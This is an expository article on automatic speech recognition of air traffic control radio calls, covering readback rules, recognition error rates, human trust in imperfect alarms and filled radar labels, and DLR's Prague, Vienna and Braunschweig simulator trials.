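# Controller and pilot reliance on automatically transcribed radio communications

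## How radio instructions become text and who is meant to check it

Air traffic controllers direct aircraft mainly by voice radio. A controller speaks a clearance (an instruction or permission, such as a new altitude, heading or speed), and the pilot repeats it. Speech recognition software can now transcribe these transmissions and enter the instructed values on the controller's screen. Some designs also show the crew a transcript, or warn the controller when the pilot repeats a clearance incorrectly. All of this output is sometimes wrong, and how much harm the errors do depends largely on whether controllers and pilots still compare it with the spoken words.

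### One exchange on the radio

To bring an arriving Air Serbia flight down to 4,000 feet, a controller might say "air serbia seven echo lima descend four thousand feet". The pilot repeats the instruction and the callsign (the flight's radio name), which is called the readback. The controller checks this against the instruction, which is called the hearback. If the pilot has said "five thousand", the controller corrects it immediately and waits for a new readback.

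The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets out this loop in its air traffic management procedures, *Doc 4444*. Crews must read back the safety-related parts of any clearance that a controller transmits by voice. These parts always include routes, runway clearances, altimeter settings, transponder codes, levels, headings and speeds. For other instructions, an acknowledgement is enough if it makes clear that the crew has understood and will comply. The controller "shall listen to the readback" and act immediately to correct any discrepancy. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) makes these duties law and adds newly assigned radio channels to the list of items to be read back. In *Chapter 2. General Control*, the United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells controllers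 to make sure that pilots acknowledge every clearance and that whatever a pilot does read back is correct.

All of these duties apply to what is spoken. The crew flies the instruction it heard and agreed to, and doesn't see the controller's notes. The controller enters those notes in the radar label, the block of data beside each aircraft on the radar screen, or on a flight strip, a paper or electronic slip for each flight. The notes matter because colleagues read them and some automatic warning functions compare the aircraft's movements with them. But if a controller clears an aircraft to 4,000 feet, the crew repeats the clearance correctly, and the label shows 5,000, the clearance is still 4,000 and the label is wrong.

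With data link, the controller sends the crew a text message that is itself the clearance, and ICAO requires no voice readback unless the local authority specifies one. An automatic transcript of a radio call may look much like a data link message on a cockpit display, but it is only a copy of the clearance, made by software that can make mistakes.

Handwritten or typed notes on a flight strip record what the controller intended to say, so they can reveal a slip of the tongue. *Importance of ATC Readback and Hearback* (2025), a paper that Pakistan presented to an ICAO meeting, includes a checklist on which observers note whether the controller compares the readback with the notations on the strip. If a controller intends 5,000 feet but says "four thousand", the pilot's correct repetition of the wrong number differs from the 5,000 on the strip. If software fills in the strip from the controller's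 voice, the strip shows 4,000 and matches the readback, so the controller has to remember the intended level to catch the slip at that point. But the automatic strip also shows the controller the words actually spoken, and the controller may notice the slip there before the pilot has finished answering. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

### From sound to a value on the screen

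Much of the European work on this technology comes from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and its partner air navigation service providers, the organisations that run air traffic control. *The HAAWAII Framework for Automatic Speech Understanding of Air Traffic Communication*, by Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, describes the processing chain in detail, and the Air Serbia call can illustrate it.

The software must first find where a transmission begins and ends. It can use the push-to-talk signal if one is available. Otherwise it looks for pauses and may cut in the wrong place. Helmke and colleagues give the example of "lufthansa one alfa taxi november november eight", in which a short pause after "taxi" produces one fragment without a destination and another without an aircraft. Their framework tries to rejoin such fragments. The software then determines whether the speaker is a controller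 or a pilot. Knowing the speaker's role beforehand raised the share of correctly extracted commands by up to 16 percentage points.

The system then converts the sound into words. Word error rates in Helmke and colleagues' data sets ranged from 1.8% to 6.2%, but this measure counts every word equally. In the Air Serbia call, dropping "feet" would do little harm, but transcribing "four" as "five" would change the clearance.

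A further component turns the words into a structured command, here ASL7EL DESCEND 4000 ft, where ASL is the airline's three-letter code. It uses an agreed set of categories, called an ontology, so that different phrasings of an instruction produce the same command. *Supporting Simulation Pilots by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Helmke, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) shows two spoken wordings that both become BAW85A DESCEND 320 FL. The *Ontology for Air Traffic Control Command Annotation* (2025) has separate categories for DESCEND, CLIMB, ALTITUDE and MAINTAIN ALTITUDE.

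Context helps greatly at this stage. Pilots often shorten their replies, and "one hundred roger" may refer to a heading or a flight level, which only the controller's preceding call can settle. The largest effect that Helmke and colleagues measured came from the list of callsigns currently on the radar, which improved command recognition by more than 20 percentage points. The list also changes the kind of error that occurs. In 2019, Kleinert, Helmke and colleagues tested a system, described in *Reducing Controller Workload by Automatic Speech Recognition Assisted Radar Label Maintenance*, that could output only callsigns it had predicted from the traffic. A misrecognised callsign therefore tends to name another real aircraft. The Air Serbia label would keep its old level, and a neighbour's label would show 4,000 feet, a level that aircraft had not been given.

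The last step is a plausibility check, which discards commands that make no sense in the current traffic. If the software has not predicted a descent to flight level 70 for an aircraft, the controller never sees that command. In a study of Prague controllers by Kleinert and colleagues, this filter cut the error rate by a factor of three, with a negligible loss of correct recognitions. The errors that pass the filter are necessarily believable, such as 5,000 feet for an arrival that the controller has sent to 4,000. These are probably also the hardest to spot at a glance.

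### Right, wrong and missing commands

Three rates describe the quality of the result. For N spoken commands,

- command recognition rate = commands extracted correctly / N
- command error rate = commands for which the system puts out something wrong / N
- rejection rate = commands for which the system puts out nothing / N

and the three add up to 100%. "Correctly" is strict. Kleinert and colleagues count a command as recognised only if callsign, type, value and any qualifier (such as left or right) are all correct, and ignore only the unit. Definitions vary a little between studies. Helmke and colleagues also count as errors commands that nobody spoke, so that their recognition and error rates can together exceed 100%.

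Suppose a controller gives 200 clearances, and the system recognises 90% correctly, gets 3% wrong and rejects 7%. Then 180 labels are right, 6 show a false value and 14 have not been updated. The 14 omissions are a nuisance, but the controller has just spoken and expects a new value. He or she can see that none has appeared and type it in, as without the software. However, the label usually still shows the previous level, and a controller who has grown used to finding the work done may not look. The 6 false entries give no such cue, because the label changes when it should, to a value of the right kind. To find the error, the controller has to read the value and compare it with the one in memory.

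For this reason, developers accept more rejections in return for fewer errors. The 2019 exercise aimed for a recognition rate above 85% and an error rate below 2.5%, but its off-the-shelf recogniser met neither target. Manual entry is also imperfect. In a later Vienna simulation, controllers without speech support entered 11% of their commands into the labels incorrectly or not at all.

Not every recognition error counted in the statistics appears on the controller's screen. In the Prague runs, the recogniser often confused left and right turns, but the label showed only the heading value. An expert watching the display therefore counted far more correct commands than were found in the later analysis of the recordings. The hidden errors would still reach any other software that used the commands.

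### Four outputs and their checkers

There is little time for checking. *The Airbus Air Traffic Control speech recognition 2018 challenge* (Pellegrini, Farinas et al., 2018) reports that transmissions in the competition's radio recordings averaged about 4.5 seconds for approach and tower control. At that length, a clearance and its readback take about nine seconds, after which the next aircraft may call. ICAO's rule on the hearback requires immediate action but sets no limit in seconds.

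Pre-filling, in which the software enters recognised clearances into the radar label or electronic strip, leaves the controller who spoke to check the entries from memory. The natural time to do this is during the four or five seconds of the readback, when the controller must also listen to the pilot and check the readback against the same memory. In Kleinert and colleagues' exercise, controllers corrected wrong values by hand but did not have to confirm correct ones, so leaving a value unchanged did not show whether the controller had checked it. The transfer of a flight to the next sector was harder still to check because the label showed no value for it. Instead, the callsign changed colour, and the controller had a limited time to reject the transfer before it took effect.

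Callsign highlighting marks an aircraft on the radar screen once the software recognises its callsign, so the controller does not have to search for it when a pilot calls. The framework of Helmke and colleagues can output the callsign while the pilot is still talking, if it comes early in the call. In the second or two before answering, the controller should check that the marked aircraft matches the callsign they heard. A wrong highlight draws attention to the wrong aircraft, but the controller's reply begins with a spoken callsign, so crews on the frequency have a chance to notice that it does not fit.

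A controller may use a transcript to reread a call that was hard to follow, but can check it independently only by asking the pilot to repeat the call. For crews, Pellegrini and colleagues list the burdens that a transcript might ease: constantly listening for their own callsign, understanding accented or noisy speech, and remembering long messages. The crew is expected to compare the text with what it heard in the moment before the readback. If the pilots read back from a faulty transcript, the controller can still catch the error during hearback, before it affects the flight path. Noise and unfamiliar accents also make speech hard for the software to transcribe, so the text is least dependable in the conditions where a crew will most want it.

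The fourth output is an alarm for a mismatch between clearance and readback. The software extracts a command from each transmission and compares the two, so a misrecognition on either side can raise a false alarm or hide a real discrepancy. Recognition is less accurate for pilots. In the Airbus competition, the best system got 10.5% of pilots' words wrong, against 5.5% of controllers' words, which Pellegrini and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of speakers and accents among pilots. The controller has to check the alarm against a fresh memory of both transmissions or repeat the clearance. The alarm can come only after the software has processed the readback, and by then the crew may already be acting on what they read back. Unlike the other outputs, the alarm also affects hearback, because a controller may begin to take its silence as proof that the readback was right. ICAO still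 requires controllers to listen to the readback when the alarm is working.

### How far each use had come by 2026

Pre-filled labels are the most mature of the four. Helmke and colleagues place them at technology readiness level 6 out of nine, based on simulator validation within SESAR, the European research programme for modernising air traffic management. Ohneiser, Helmke and colleagues (2025), in *Process Model for Integration of Speech Recognition and Understanding*, describe the technology as about to enter operations. DLR has licensed its speech understanding software to the Heidelberg company EML Speech Technology, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking names controllers on the apron at Frankfurt, where aircraft park and manoeuvre, as the first planned users. The work with the Swiss provider Skyguide has been an evaluation on recordings. Helmke, Ohneiser and colleagues (2025), in *DLR--Skyguide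 Cooperation Speech Understanding Results for Skyguide Voice Recordings*, took models trained for Vienna and tested them on more than 4,000 utterances from Zurich.

In May 2026, the equipment maker Rohde & Schwarz (2026) announced CERTIUM AI, a product it developed with DLR to feed information from radio calls into radar displays and flight data systems. The company promised live demonstrations at a trade fair in Lisbon. It also described projects tailored to each customer and early detection of "potential inconsistencies", which may include readback mismatches. None of these documents mentions a control room where controllers already use automatically filled labels in live traffic.

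Callsign highlighting and readback checking have a shorter record. The HAAWAII project, from which the framework of Helmke and colleagues takes its name, built and validated both. Its applications included controller and pilot speech from the London terminal area and Icelandic en-route airspace. Researchers were still developing methods for readback monitoring in May 2026, when *SCOPE* (2026) proposed a framework that uses a large language model.

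Ohneiser and colleagues describe a US archive, held by the FAA, that can in principle supply audio from 129 facilities, with more than 200,000 hours of recordings a month. The recordings can be used for training and later analysis, but the archive does not display anything to controllers. In 2018, Pellegrini and colleagues called reliable transcription, together with automatic identification of the addressed aircraft, a first step towards assistance in the cockpit. The best entry in their competition scored 82% on identifying the aircraft, by a measure that combines missed and falsely detected callsigns.

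## Theory of trust in imperfect automation: unnoticed errors and false alarms

A readback alarm can fail to sound when the pilot has repeated the clearance wrongly, which is a miss, or sound when the readback was right, which is a false alarm. In signal detection theory, the statistical account of such decisions, a justified alarm is a hit and a justified silence is a correct rejection. With a given quality of speech recognition, designers can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms. A system that warns of every small difference between the transcripts of the clearance and the readback catches more wrong readbacks but also interrupts controllers more often when the readback was right. Most research on how people respond to such errors comes from other settings, including simulated drone flights, car driving and baggage screening.

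### Reliance and compliance

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance with a warning system, which is the tendency to do what an alarm calls for, from reliance on it, which is the tendency to do nothing as long as no alarm sounds. A controller complies by asking the pilot to confirm after a mismatch alarm, and relies on the system by turning to the next aircraft because no alarm has sounded.

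Compliance and reliance should depend on different errors. False alarms make an alarm less worth responding to because fewer alarms are correct, and misses make silence less trustworthy because fewer silences are correct. A rational controller would therefore comply less after a long run of false alarms and rely less after a long run of misses, in each case without changing the other response. People do not follow this pattern so closely. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), participants made poor use of the warnings whether or not they were valid. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, later tested how independent the two responses are.

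Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran an experiment with many more automation errors than earlier ones. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge elsewhere on the screen. Reading the gauge took effort because they had to add thousands from a bar to hundreds from a needle and compare the sum with a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds. When the value left the range, they had to press a key. Each student completed 80 trials after practice, and the gauge went out of range in 40 of them.

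One group worked without help, and another had a perfect aid, a synthetic voice that announced every failure. In the false-alarm group the voice announced all 40 failures but also spoke on 32 of the 40 normal trials. In the miss group it announced only 8 failures and gave no false alarms. Both imperfect aids were right on 60% of trials. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether their answer was correct.

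As predicted, misses left students' compliance intact but made them stop trusting the aid's silence. Students in the miss group answered genuine alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds), and they reported 95% of the failures that the aid missed. The extra watching made their joystick tracking less accurate. Their average tracking error was 182, compared with 131 or less in the groups with a perfect aid or no aid.

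False alarms hurt performance more than predicted. Students in that group accepted 93% of the genuine alarms but took 1.69 seconds to answer them, probably because they checked the gauge first, and they still accepted 35% of the false ones. Their ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′) was 2.04, compared with 3.03 for students who had no aid. Their tracking error was 243, even though Dixon and colleagues measured it only in the seconds before any alarm or failure. This aid never missed a failure, so a rational user would have ignored the gauge until the voice alarm sounded. The students kept looking at it, so false alarms had reduced their reliance as well as their compliance. The difference in tracking error between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant, so in this experiment false alarms were worse than misses for the monitored task and at least as bad for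 tracking.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that people come to distrust the whole device because false alarms are obvious and irritating, whereas misses may go unnoticed. The many spoken alarms may also have drawn attention to the gauge. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues found a similar shift in attention in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, which tracked the gaze of pilots flying a simulated drone with similar aids. Frequent false alarms drew the pilots' eyes to the instruments the alarm monitored and away from their other tasks.

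However, false alarms do not always do more harm than misses. In experiments with a cockpit traffic display, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that alerts prone to misses hurt performance, while a setting with four false alarms for every miss improved it. The joystick experiment also had only about eight students per group, and its conditions were extreme. Its false-alarm group heard an alarm on 80% of normal trials, failures occurred on half of all trials, and participants always found out afterwards whether an alarm had been right. Wrong readbacks are much rarer than those failures, and a controller who ignores a true alarm may not discover the mistake until the aircraft moves.

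### Complacency and automation bias

Students who expect an aid to miss four failures in five will keep checking it. Aids that are nearly always right can lead to complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

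They explain it by how people allocate attention. The rarer the errors, the less often a check finds one, though each check takes the same effort. The system described earlier fills in 90% of clearances correctly, gets 3% wrong and leaves 7% blank. Of the 93 values shown per 100 clearances, 3 are false, so a controller has to check 31 values on average to find one error. If better recognition cuts the error rate to 1%, that number rises to about 100. Under high workload, comparing labels with memory also takes time the controller needs for monitoring the radar picture. A controller may therefore check less often without deciding to.

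Automation bias means letting an automated output replace one's own search for information. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied it in the late 1990s with airline pilots in a simulator. They distinguished omission errors, in which pilots fail to act because the automation has not prompted them, from commission errors, in which pilots follow a wrong prompt although other instruments contradict it. The pilots made both kinds. Those who said they felt personally accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the experimenters' attempts to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect, which suggests that reminders in training may not solve the problem. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there. Controllers may be vulnerable to the same effect, since they usually have only their memory of the spoken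 clearance to check a label against, and a label that shows 5,000 feet may alter their memory of having said 4,000.

Missing advice and wrong advice can have different effects. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared the two at the first failure after a long run of correct operation. They linked missing advice to complacency and wrong advice to automation bias. In radar labels, missing advice is a rejection and wrong advice is a false entry. A controller who isn't looking at the label will overlook either one, but a false entry can also mislead a controller who reads it.

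### How accurate must an aid be?

Designers often cite 70% as the approximate reliability below which an aid is supposed to be worse than none. The figure comes from a 2007 analysis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who collected 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance from 16 studies. They scored each comparison by whether the aid significantly helped, significantly harmed or made no clear difference. A regression line through the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. Reliability here means the proportion of all cases, alarms and silences together, in which the aid was right.

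Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise for the FAA, which wanted to know whether its conflict probe was accurate enough to show on the main radar screen. The probe is a program that predicts, up to 20 minutes ahead, when two aircraft will come too close. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured how large each effect was, where Wickens and Dixon had recorded only whether it was significant. The best-fitting line was

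effect of the aid (in standard deviations) = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which crosses zero at 0.65. That looks like confirmation, but the confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from an aid, and both came from the same laboratory and used similar tasks. Without them the line would have had no crossing point. Two of the most favourable comparisons came from students doing a single, artificial search task, and only one of the 12 studies concerned air traffic control. Rein and colleagues add that experienced controllers already perform well without help, so an aid that is right 80% or 90% of the time might still disturb them.

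The general trend is better established than the exact figure. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two more accurate aids improved people's judgements and the 60% aid did not, although people generally benefited less from an aid than its accuracy would have allowed.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a tool that pointed out coming conflicts between aircraft. When the tool worked reliably, the controllers performed better and reported less mental workload. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than controllers working manually. The usual explanation is that they were relying on the tool to find conflicts.

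Ericka Rovira and Raja Parasuraman also tested certified controllers with imperfect conflict aids, in the only air traffic control experiment that Rein and colleagues included. An aid that found only 67% of conflicts but never gave a false alarm made practically no difference (0.07 standard deviations). An aid that found every conflict, but for which one in four alerts was false, brought a significant improvement of 0.49. The order was the reverse in the joystick experiment. However, the aids also differed somewhat in overall reliability, and a false conflict alert is easy to dismiss if the controller can see both aircraft on the screen, while a false readback alarm is harder to dismiss because the controller can no longer hear the readback.

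Reliability figures can mislead when the event to be detected is rare. In the FAA's recordings from the Washington control centre, the conflict probe was right in 92% of cases if the count included every pair of aircraft for which it correctly gave no alert. Many of those pairs were too far apart to worry any controller. When Rein and colleagues excluded all the correct non-alerts, the figure dropped to 10%. Likewise, if pilots get 2% of readbacks wrong, a readback alarm that never sounds is right 98% of the time but detects no errors.

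### One alarm in four

It is more informative to count alarms. Suppose that controllers and pilots complete 1,000 exchanges and that pilots repeat 2% of the clearances wrongly, which gives 20 wrong readbacks and 980 right ones. A detector that finds 80% of the errors and falsely flags 5% of the correct readbacks will produce 16 true alarms (80% of 20) and 49 false ones (5% of 980). Of 65 alarms in total, 16 are right, or about one in four. In general,

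share of alarms that are right = h × p / (h × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of readbacks that are wrong, h the share of these that the detector finds, and f the share of correct readbacks that it flags. The false alarms dominate because correct readbacks outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. At about nine seconds per exchange, a controller on a continuously busy frequency would hear a false alarm roughly every three minutes.

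The following table varies one input at a time.

| Wrong readbacks | Errors found | Correct readbacks flagged | True alarms per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Errors missed | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 5% | 16 | 49 | 4 | 25% |
| 2% | 95% | 5% | 19 | 49 | 1 | 28% |
| 2% | 80% | 1% | 16 | 10 | 4 | 62% |
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 40 | 48 | 10 | 46% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 5% | 4 | 50 | 1 | 7% |

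Making the detector much more sensitive barely changes the share of alarms that are right, but cutting its false flag rate from 5% to 1% more than doubles that share. If very careful pilots make an error in only one readback out of 200, the detector with the 5% rate is wrong in 13 out of 14 alarms. A device that works tolerably at a busy airport with many foreign crews could therefore be a nuisance in a quiet sector.

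A false-flag rate of 5% is not pessimistic, because a serious error in either transcript can set off the alarm. If the software gets 3% of controllers' commands and 3% of pilots' commands wrong, and the errors are unrelated, about 6% of exchanges will contain at least one error. To keep false flags near 1%, the system has to use other information, such as its confidence score for each transcript, and raise no alarm when a transcript is uncertain.

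When the FAA's conflict probe was tested on recorded traffic from Chicago, the results almost exactly matched this example. The probe found 94% of conflicts and falsely flagged 12.6% of the other encounters, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. These rates imply that just under 2% of all encounters were conflicts. When engineers excluded aircraft that had strayed well off their assigned routes, the probe falsely flagged only 5.3% of the other encounters, and about 25% of its alerts were correct. According to Rein and colleagues, controllers generally thought that the existing probe gave far too many false or nuisance alerts.

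### Where to set the alarm threshold

Whether one true alarm in four is good enough depends on the cost of each error. Let P be the probability, given everything the system has recognised, that a particular readback is wrong. Let M be the cost of leaving a wrong readback uncorrected and F the cost of interrupting a controller for nothing. If the controller always responds to an alarm, silence has an expected cost of P × M and an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − P) × F. The system should therefore sound the alarm when

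P > F / (F + M)

If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a needless interruption, the alarm should sound whenever the probability of an error is above 9%. If it is a hundred times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 1%. For the detector in the example, 16 corrected errors justify 49 interruptions if the harm of a missed error (M) is a little more than three times the harm of a needless interruption (F). Few people would rate an uncorrected altitude error as less harmful than that, so by this calculation the alarm is clearly worth having.

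But the formula leads to an absurd result. Since 2% of readbacks are wrong, a 1% threshold is below the average risk, so the alarm would sound after nearly every exchange unless the software had good evidence that the readback was correct. Controllers would soon stop responding. The harm from a false alarm is therefore not fixed, because each one also makes the next true alarm less effective.

This loss can reverse the choice, as a hypothetical example shows. A strict detector finds 60% of errors and flags 1% of correct readbacks, so in 1,000 exchanges it gives 12 true alarms and about 10 false ones. A more sensitive detector gives 16 true alarms and 49 false ones. If controllers act on every alarm, the sensitive detector corrects four more errors but causes 39 more interruptions, which is worthwhile whenever M exceeds about ten times F. Now suppose that controllers act on 95% of alarms from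 the strict detector but only 70% from the sensitive one, because they have learned that most of its alarms are false. The strict detector then corrects 11.4 errors and the sensitive one 11.2, so the extra interruptions bring no benefit. Safety analysts can estimate the consequences of an uncorrected readback error, but only experiments with controllers can show how fast compliance falls.

### Predictions for filled labels and readback alarms

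Nothing marks a false value in a pre-filled label, which creates the conditions for complacency. Controllers are therefore likely to overlook more false entries as traffic increases and as the system becomes more accurate. A more accurate system is not necessarily worse overall. Suppose the software gets 3% of 1,000 clearances wrong and controllers catch 70% of the false entries, leaving nine. With an error rate of 1%, nine would also remain if controllers caught only 10%, and fewer would remain if they caught more. Better recognition can therefore reduce uncaught errors by less than it reduces recognition errors, and the remaining errors will tend to be ones that nobody is looking for.

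The joystick experiment gives too favourable a picture of this case. Students caught 95% of the aid's misses, but they knew that misses were common and could reread the gauge on the screen. A controller cannot check the spoken words again unless a transcript or replay is available. In a simulator trial with an error rate of 3%, a run with 200 clearances contains about six false entries, too few to estimate reliably how often a controller overlooks one.

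Mismatch alarms are noticeable, so the risk lies in how controllers respond to them. After many false alarms, controllers will probably respond more slowly or only after checking, and because they have no gauge to consult, they would have to check by asking the pilot again. Recordings of how controllers respond to false conflict alerts in live traffic are a better guide to the size of this effect than students' reaction times. The loss of reliance that Dixon and colleagues observed could be useful here. Controllers who distrust the absence of an alarm will keep listening to readbacks, as ICAO requires, although this may take attention away from scanning the traffic.

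With an alarm that is seldom wrong, the opposite risk is that controllers stop checking readbacks themselves. Suppose that controllers alone notice 15 of the 20 wrong readbacks in 1,000 exchanges. If they keep listening as carefully, respond to every alarm, and miss errors independently of the detector, the detector finds four of the five they overlook and one error gets through. If they leave the checking entirely to the detector, it finds 16, only one more than they noticed without it. A detector that found only 70% would find 14, one fewer than they noticed alone. The assumption of independent misses is also optimistic, because noise and unfamiliar accents make speech harder to recognise for both the software and the controller.

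## Simulator trials of automatically filled radar labels in approach control

Approach controllers line up arriving aircraft for landing and give each one several altitudes, speeds and headings within a short time. These values all belong in the radar label, so entering them automatically could save a lot of work. DLR tested this in 2015 in simulations of Düsseldorf approach, using a research speech recogniser and a prototype display. According to Kleinert and colleagues, speech support cut the controllers' clicking time to a third, allowed two more landings an hour and saved about 60 litres of fuel per flight. DLR and its partners ran two further trials, in 2019 and 2022, which provide more information about how controllers handle recognition errors.

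### Prague and Vienna controllers with a commercial recogniser, 2019

Four controllers from Prague and two from Vienna took part in the 2019 trial, which used a simulator at Rungis, near Paris, owned by Thales, the maker of the radar display. The speech recogniser was a commercial Nuance product designed mainly for dictation. Each controller completed two runs with speech support and two without, in medium and heavy traffic, and alone handled duties that several people share in busier hours. Prague combines positions in this way when traffic is light, but Vienna never does. Afterwards, DLR staff transcribed all 6,600 commands by hand.

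The system recognised between 31% and 82% of commands correctly, depending on the controller. Its Nuance language pack modelled British speakers and had not been adapted to Czech or Austrian accents. The grammar followed ICAO phraseology with a few local additions, and the Vienna controllers departed from that phraseology much more than the Prague controllers did. An earlier EU-funded project, MALORCA, had trained its software on both accents and reached 91.7% for Prague and 85.2% for Vienna. The poor results of 2019 therefore probably reflect the product and its preparation more than the limits of speech recognition in general.

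A plausibility check kept most of the resulting errors off the screen. Every ten seconds, a prediction program used radar, flight plan and weather data to list the commands a controller might reasonably give next, and the software discarded any recognised command that was not on the list. The command error rate was 14.7% to 22.6% without the check and 4.8% to 6.6% with it.

The check depends on accurate predictions. For Prague, the program had learned from recordings of real traffic, and it failed to predict only two of the 1,461 commands whose recognition was mandatory. The combined Vienna sector existed only in the simulator, so the program learned from 3,400 commands the team had recorded in preliminary trials. The check cut errors there too, but it also discarded many correct recognitions.

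Even the reduced error rates were about twice the project's limit of 2.5%. A Prague run contained about 250 commands in 45 minutes, so the system still produced a wrong output roughly every three minutes, though not all of these errors were visible in the label. Correcting the visible ones took too much of the controllers' capacity even in medium traffic.

Recognition delays created further work for controllers. The software began to process a call only after the controller had released the push-to-talk button, and the value sometimes took too long to appear. Controllers often concluded that the software had missed the command and started to enter the value by hand while it was already on its way to the label. A correct but late recognition could therefore take more effort than no recognition at all. For the first few seconds, controllers checking the label also cannot tell a late value from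 a missing one.

Kleinert and colleagues ranked the possible faults by how much they intrude on the controller's work. The following table lists them from mildest to worst.

| Fault | Example | What the controller has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing recognised | The label does not change | Enter the command by hand, as without the software |
| Wrong callsign, no command shown | The wrong aircraft lights up | Enter the command by hand, after a distraction |
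| Wrong value | Flight level 210 instead of 200 | Notice the wrong number and replace it |
| Wrong type of command | A heading of 200 instead of a speed of 200 knots | Delete the false entry and enter the right one |
| Command assigned to the wrong aircraft | A neighbour's label receives the new level | Delete the entry, find the right aircraft and enter the command there |

Kleinert and colleagues concluded that no recognition is better than a wrong one. The ranking mainly measures the effort of correcting the label once the controller has noticed the error, and they add that in the last three cases the controller may not notice it. But a controller can also overlook a missing entry, especially when the system is slow.

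Kleinert and colleagues checked the trial's results and the controllers' questionnaires against a list of criteria, separately for each group. Both groups met the criteria for an acceptable level of trust and for a display that helps controllers detect system errors. But both failed the criterion that controllers should find the system acceptable, and both failed the safety criterion for the number and severity of errors the system introduced. Severe human errors were within tolerable limits in the Prague group but not in the Vienna group.

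Only six controllers took part, so these results are impressions more than measurements. They suggest that a satisfactory trust rating is weak evidence that a system performs well, since this one received such a rating despite missing its recognition targets by a wide margin. Most of the controllers thought filled labels could reduce their workload if recognition became much better.

### The Vienna trial of 2022

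For the 2022 trial, DLR used the HAAWAII project's speech understanding software, which starts to recognise words while the controller is still talking. *Validating Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Pre-Filling Radar Labels* (Ahrenhold, Helmke and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial in detail. Twelve controllers from Austro Control, the Austrian air navigation service provider, came to DLR's simulator in Braunschweig between September and November. They were 25 to 44 years old and had an average of eight years of experience.

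Each controller worked alone, guiding all arrivals to one Vienna runway. The medium scenario had 30 arrivals an hour and the heavy one had 42. After a training run, each controller completed both scenarios with speech support and both without it. Each run lasted 35 minutes, giving 14 hours of simulated traffic in each condition.

Without support, the controllers had to enter every clearance with the mouse by clicking a field in the label and choosing a value from a menu. With support, the recognised values appeared in the label in purple, and the top line showed a green mark for accepting them and a yellow one for rejecting them. The controllers could click either mark or correct a value through the menu. If they did nothing for ten seconds, the system accepted the values.

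Accepted values turned the same light green as all other clearances, so the label no longer showed whether the controller had checked them. DLR based the ten-second period on the Düsseldorf simulations and the 2019 trial, and the 2022 trial did not compare it with other settings.

Ten seconds is a short time at this pace of work. In the supported runs, the controllers gave almost 6,400 commands that affected the label, an average of one every eight seconds. The values arrived in groups because one call can contain several commands. Even so, the pilot's readback took up part of the ten seconds, and the next aircraft might call before the time was up.

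### Comparing the labels with the spoken words

An observer sitting beside the controller could not have counted the label errors reliably. Ahrenhold and colleagues point out that people who transcribe speech after hearing it only once get about 4% to 11% of the words wrong, which is at least as large as the effect they wanted to measure. They therefore reconstructed what the labels should have contained:

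1. During the runs, the software recorded every mouse click that changed a label field.
2. Afterwards, DLR staff transcribed all the controllers' calls and translated them into commands by hand.
3. The researchers replayed these commands through the software that fills the labels, which produced the correct content of every field at every moment.
4. A program compared this with the content during the run, and the researchers repeated the comparison whenever they found a mistake in the transcripts.

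The method counts a label as correct if it matches what the controller said. This fits the rule that the crew flies the instruction it heard, but slips of the tongue go undetected. If a controller says the wrong number and the software enters it, the label counts as correct, but if a controller working without the software makes the same slip and then enters the intended number, the label counts as an error.

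The system recognised 92.5% of commands correctly, got 2.4% wrong and rejected the other 5.1% when scored only on callsign, command type and value. Ahrenhold and colleagues report that using the system reduced the share of wrong or missing label entries from 11% to 4%.

These two percentages appear to come from a first count that the researchers later revised. If a controller said "250 knots" but left 240 in the label, the first count recorded two errors, a missing 250 and an additional 240. The revised count records only a missing value. The researchers also stopped counting as missing some entries that Vienna controllers have no reason to make, such as a heading given together with the instrument approach clearance. That change alone cut the number of missing headings in the runs without support from 351 to 108.

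The table below shows the revised figures. In each pair, the first number is for runs without support and the second for runs with it. The columns do not add up exactly because the researchers adjusted the counts for practice effects.

| Label field | Spoken commands | Missing or replaced values | Values nobody had spoken | Recognition rate with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 1,950 / 1,978 | 58 / 19 | 11 / 15 | 95% |
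| Speed | 1,102 / 1,183 | 70 / 17 | 15 / 2 | 89% |
| Heading | 936 / 894 | 108 / 13 | 4 / 10 | 94% |
| Waypoint | 598 / 604 | 29 / 18 | 11 / 24 | 87% |
| Transition (standard route to the final approach) | 301 / 289 | 90 / 22 | 11 / 1 | 88% |
| Rate of climb or descent | 63 / 64 | 13 / 6 | 2 / 0 | 74% |
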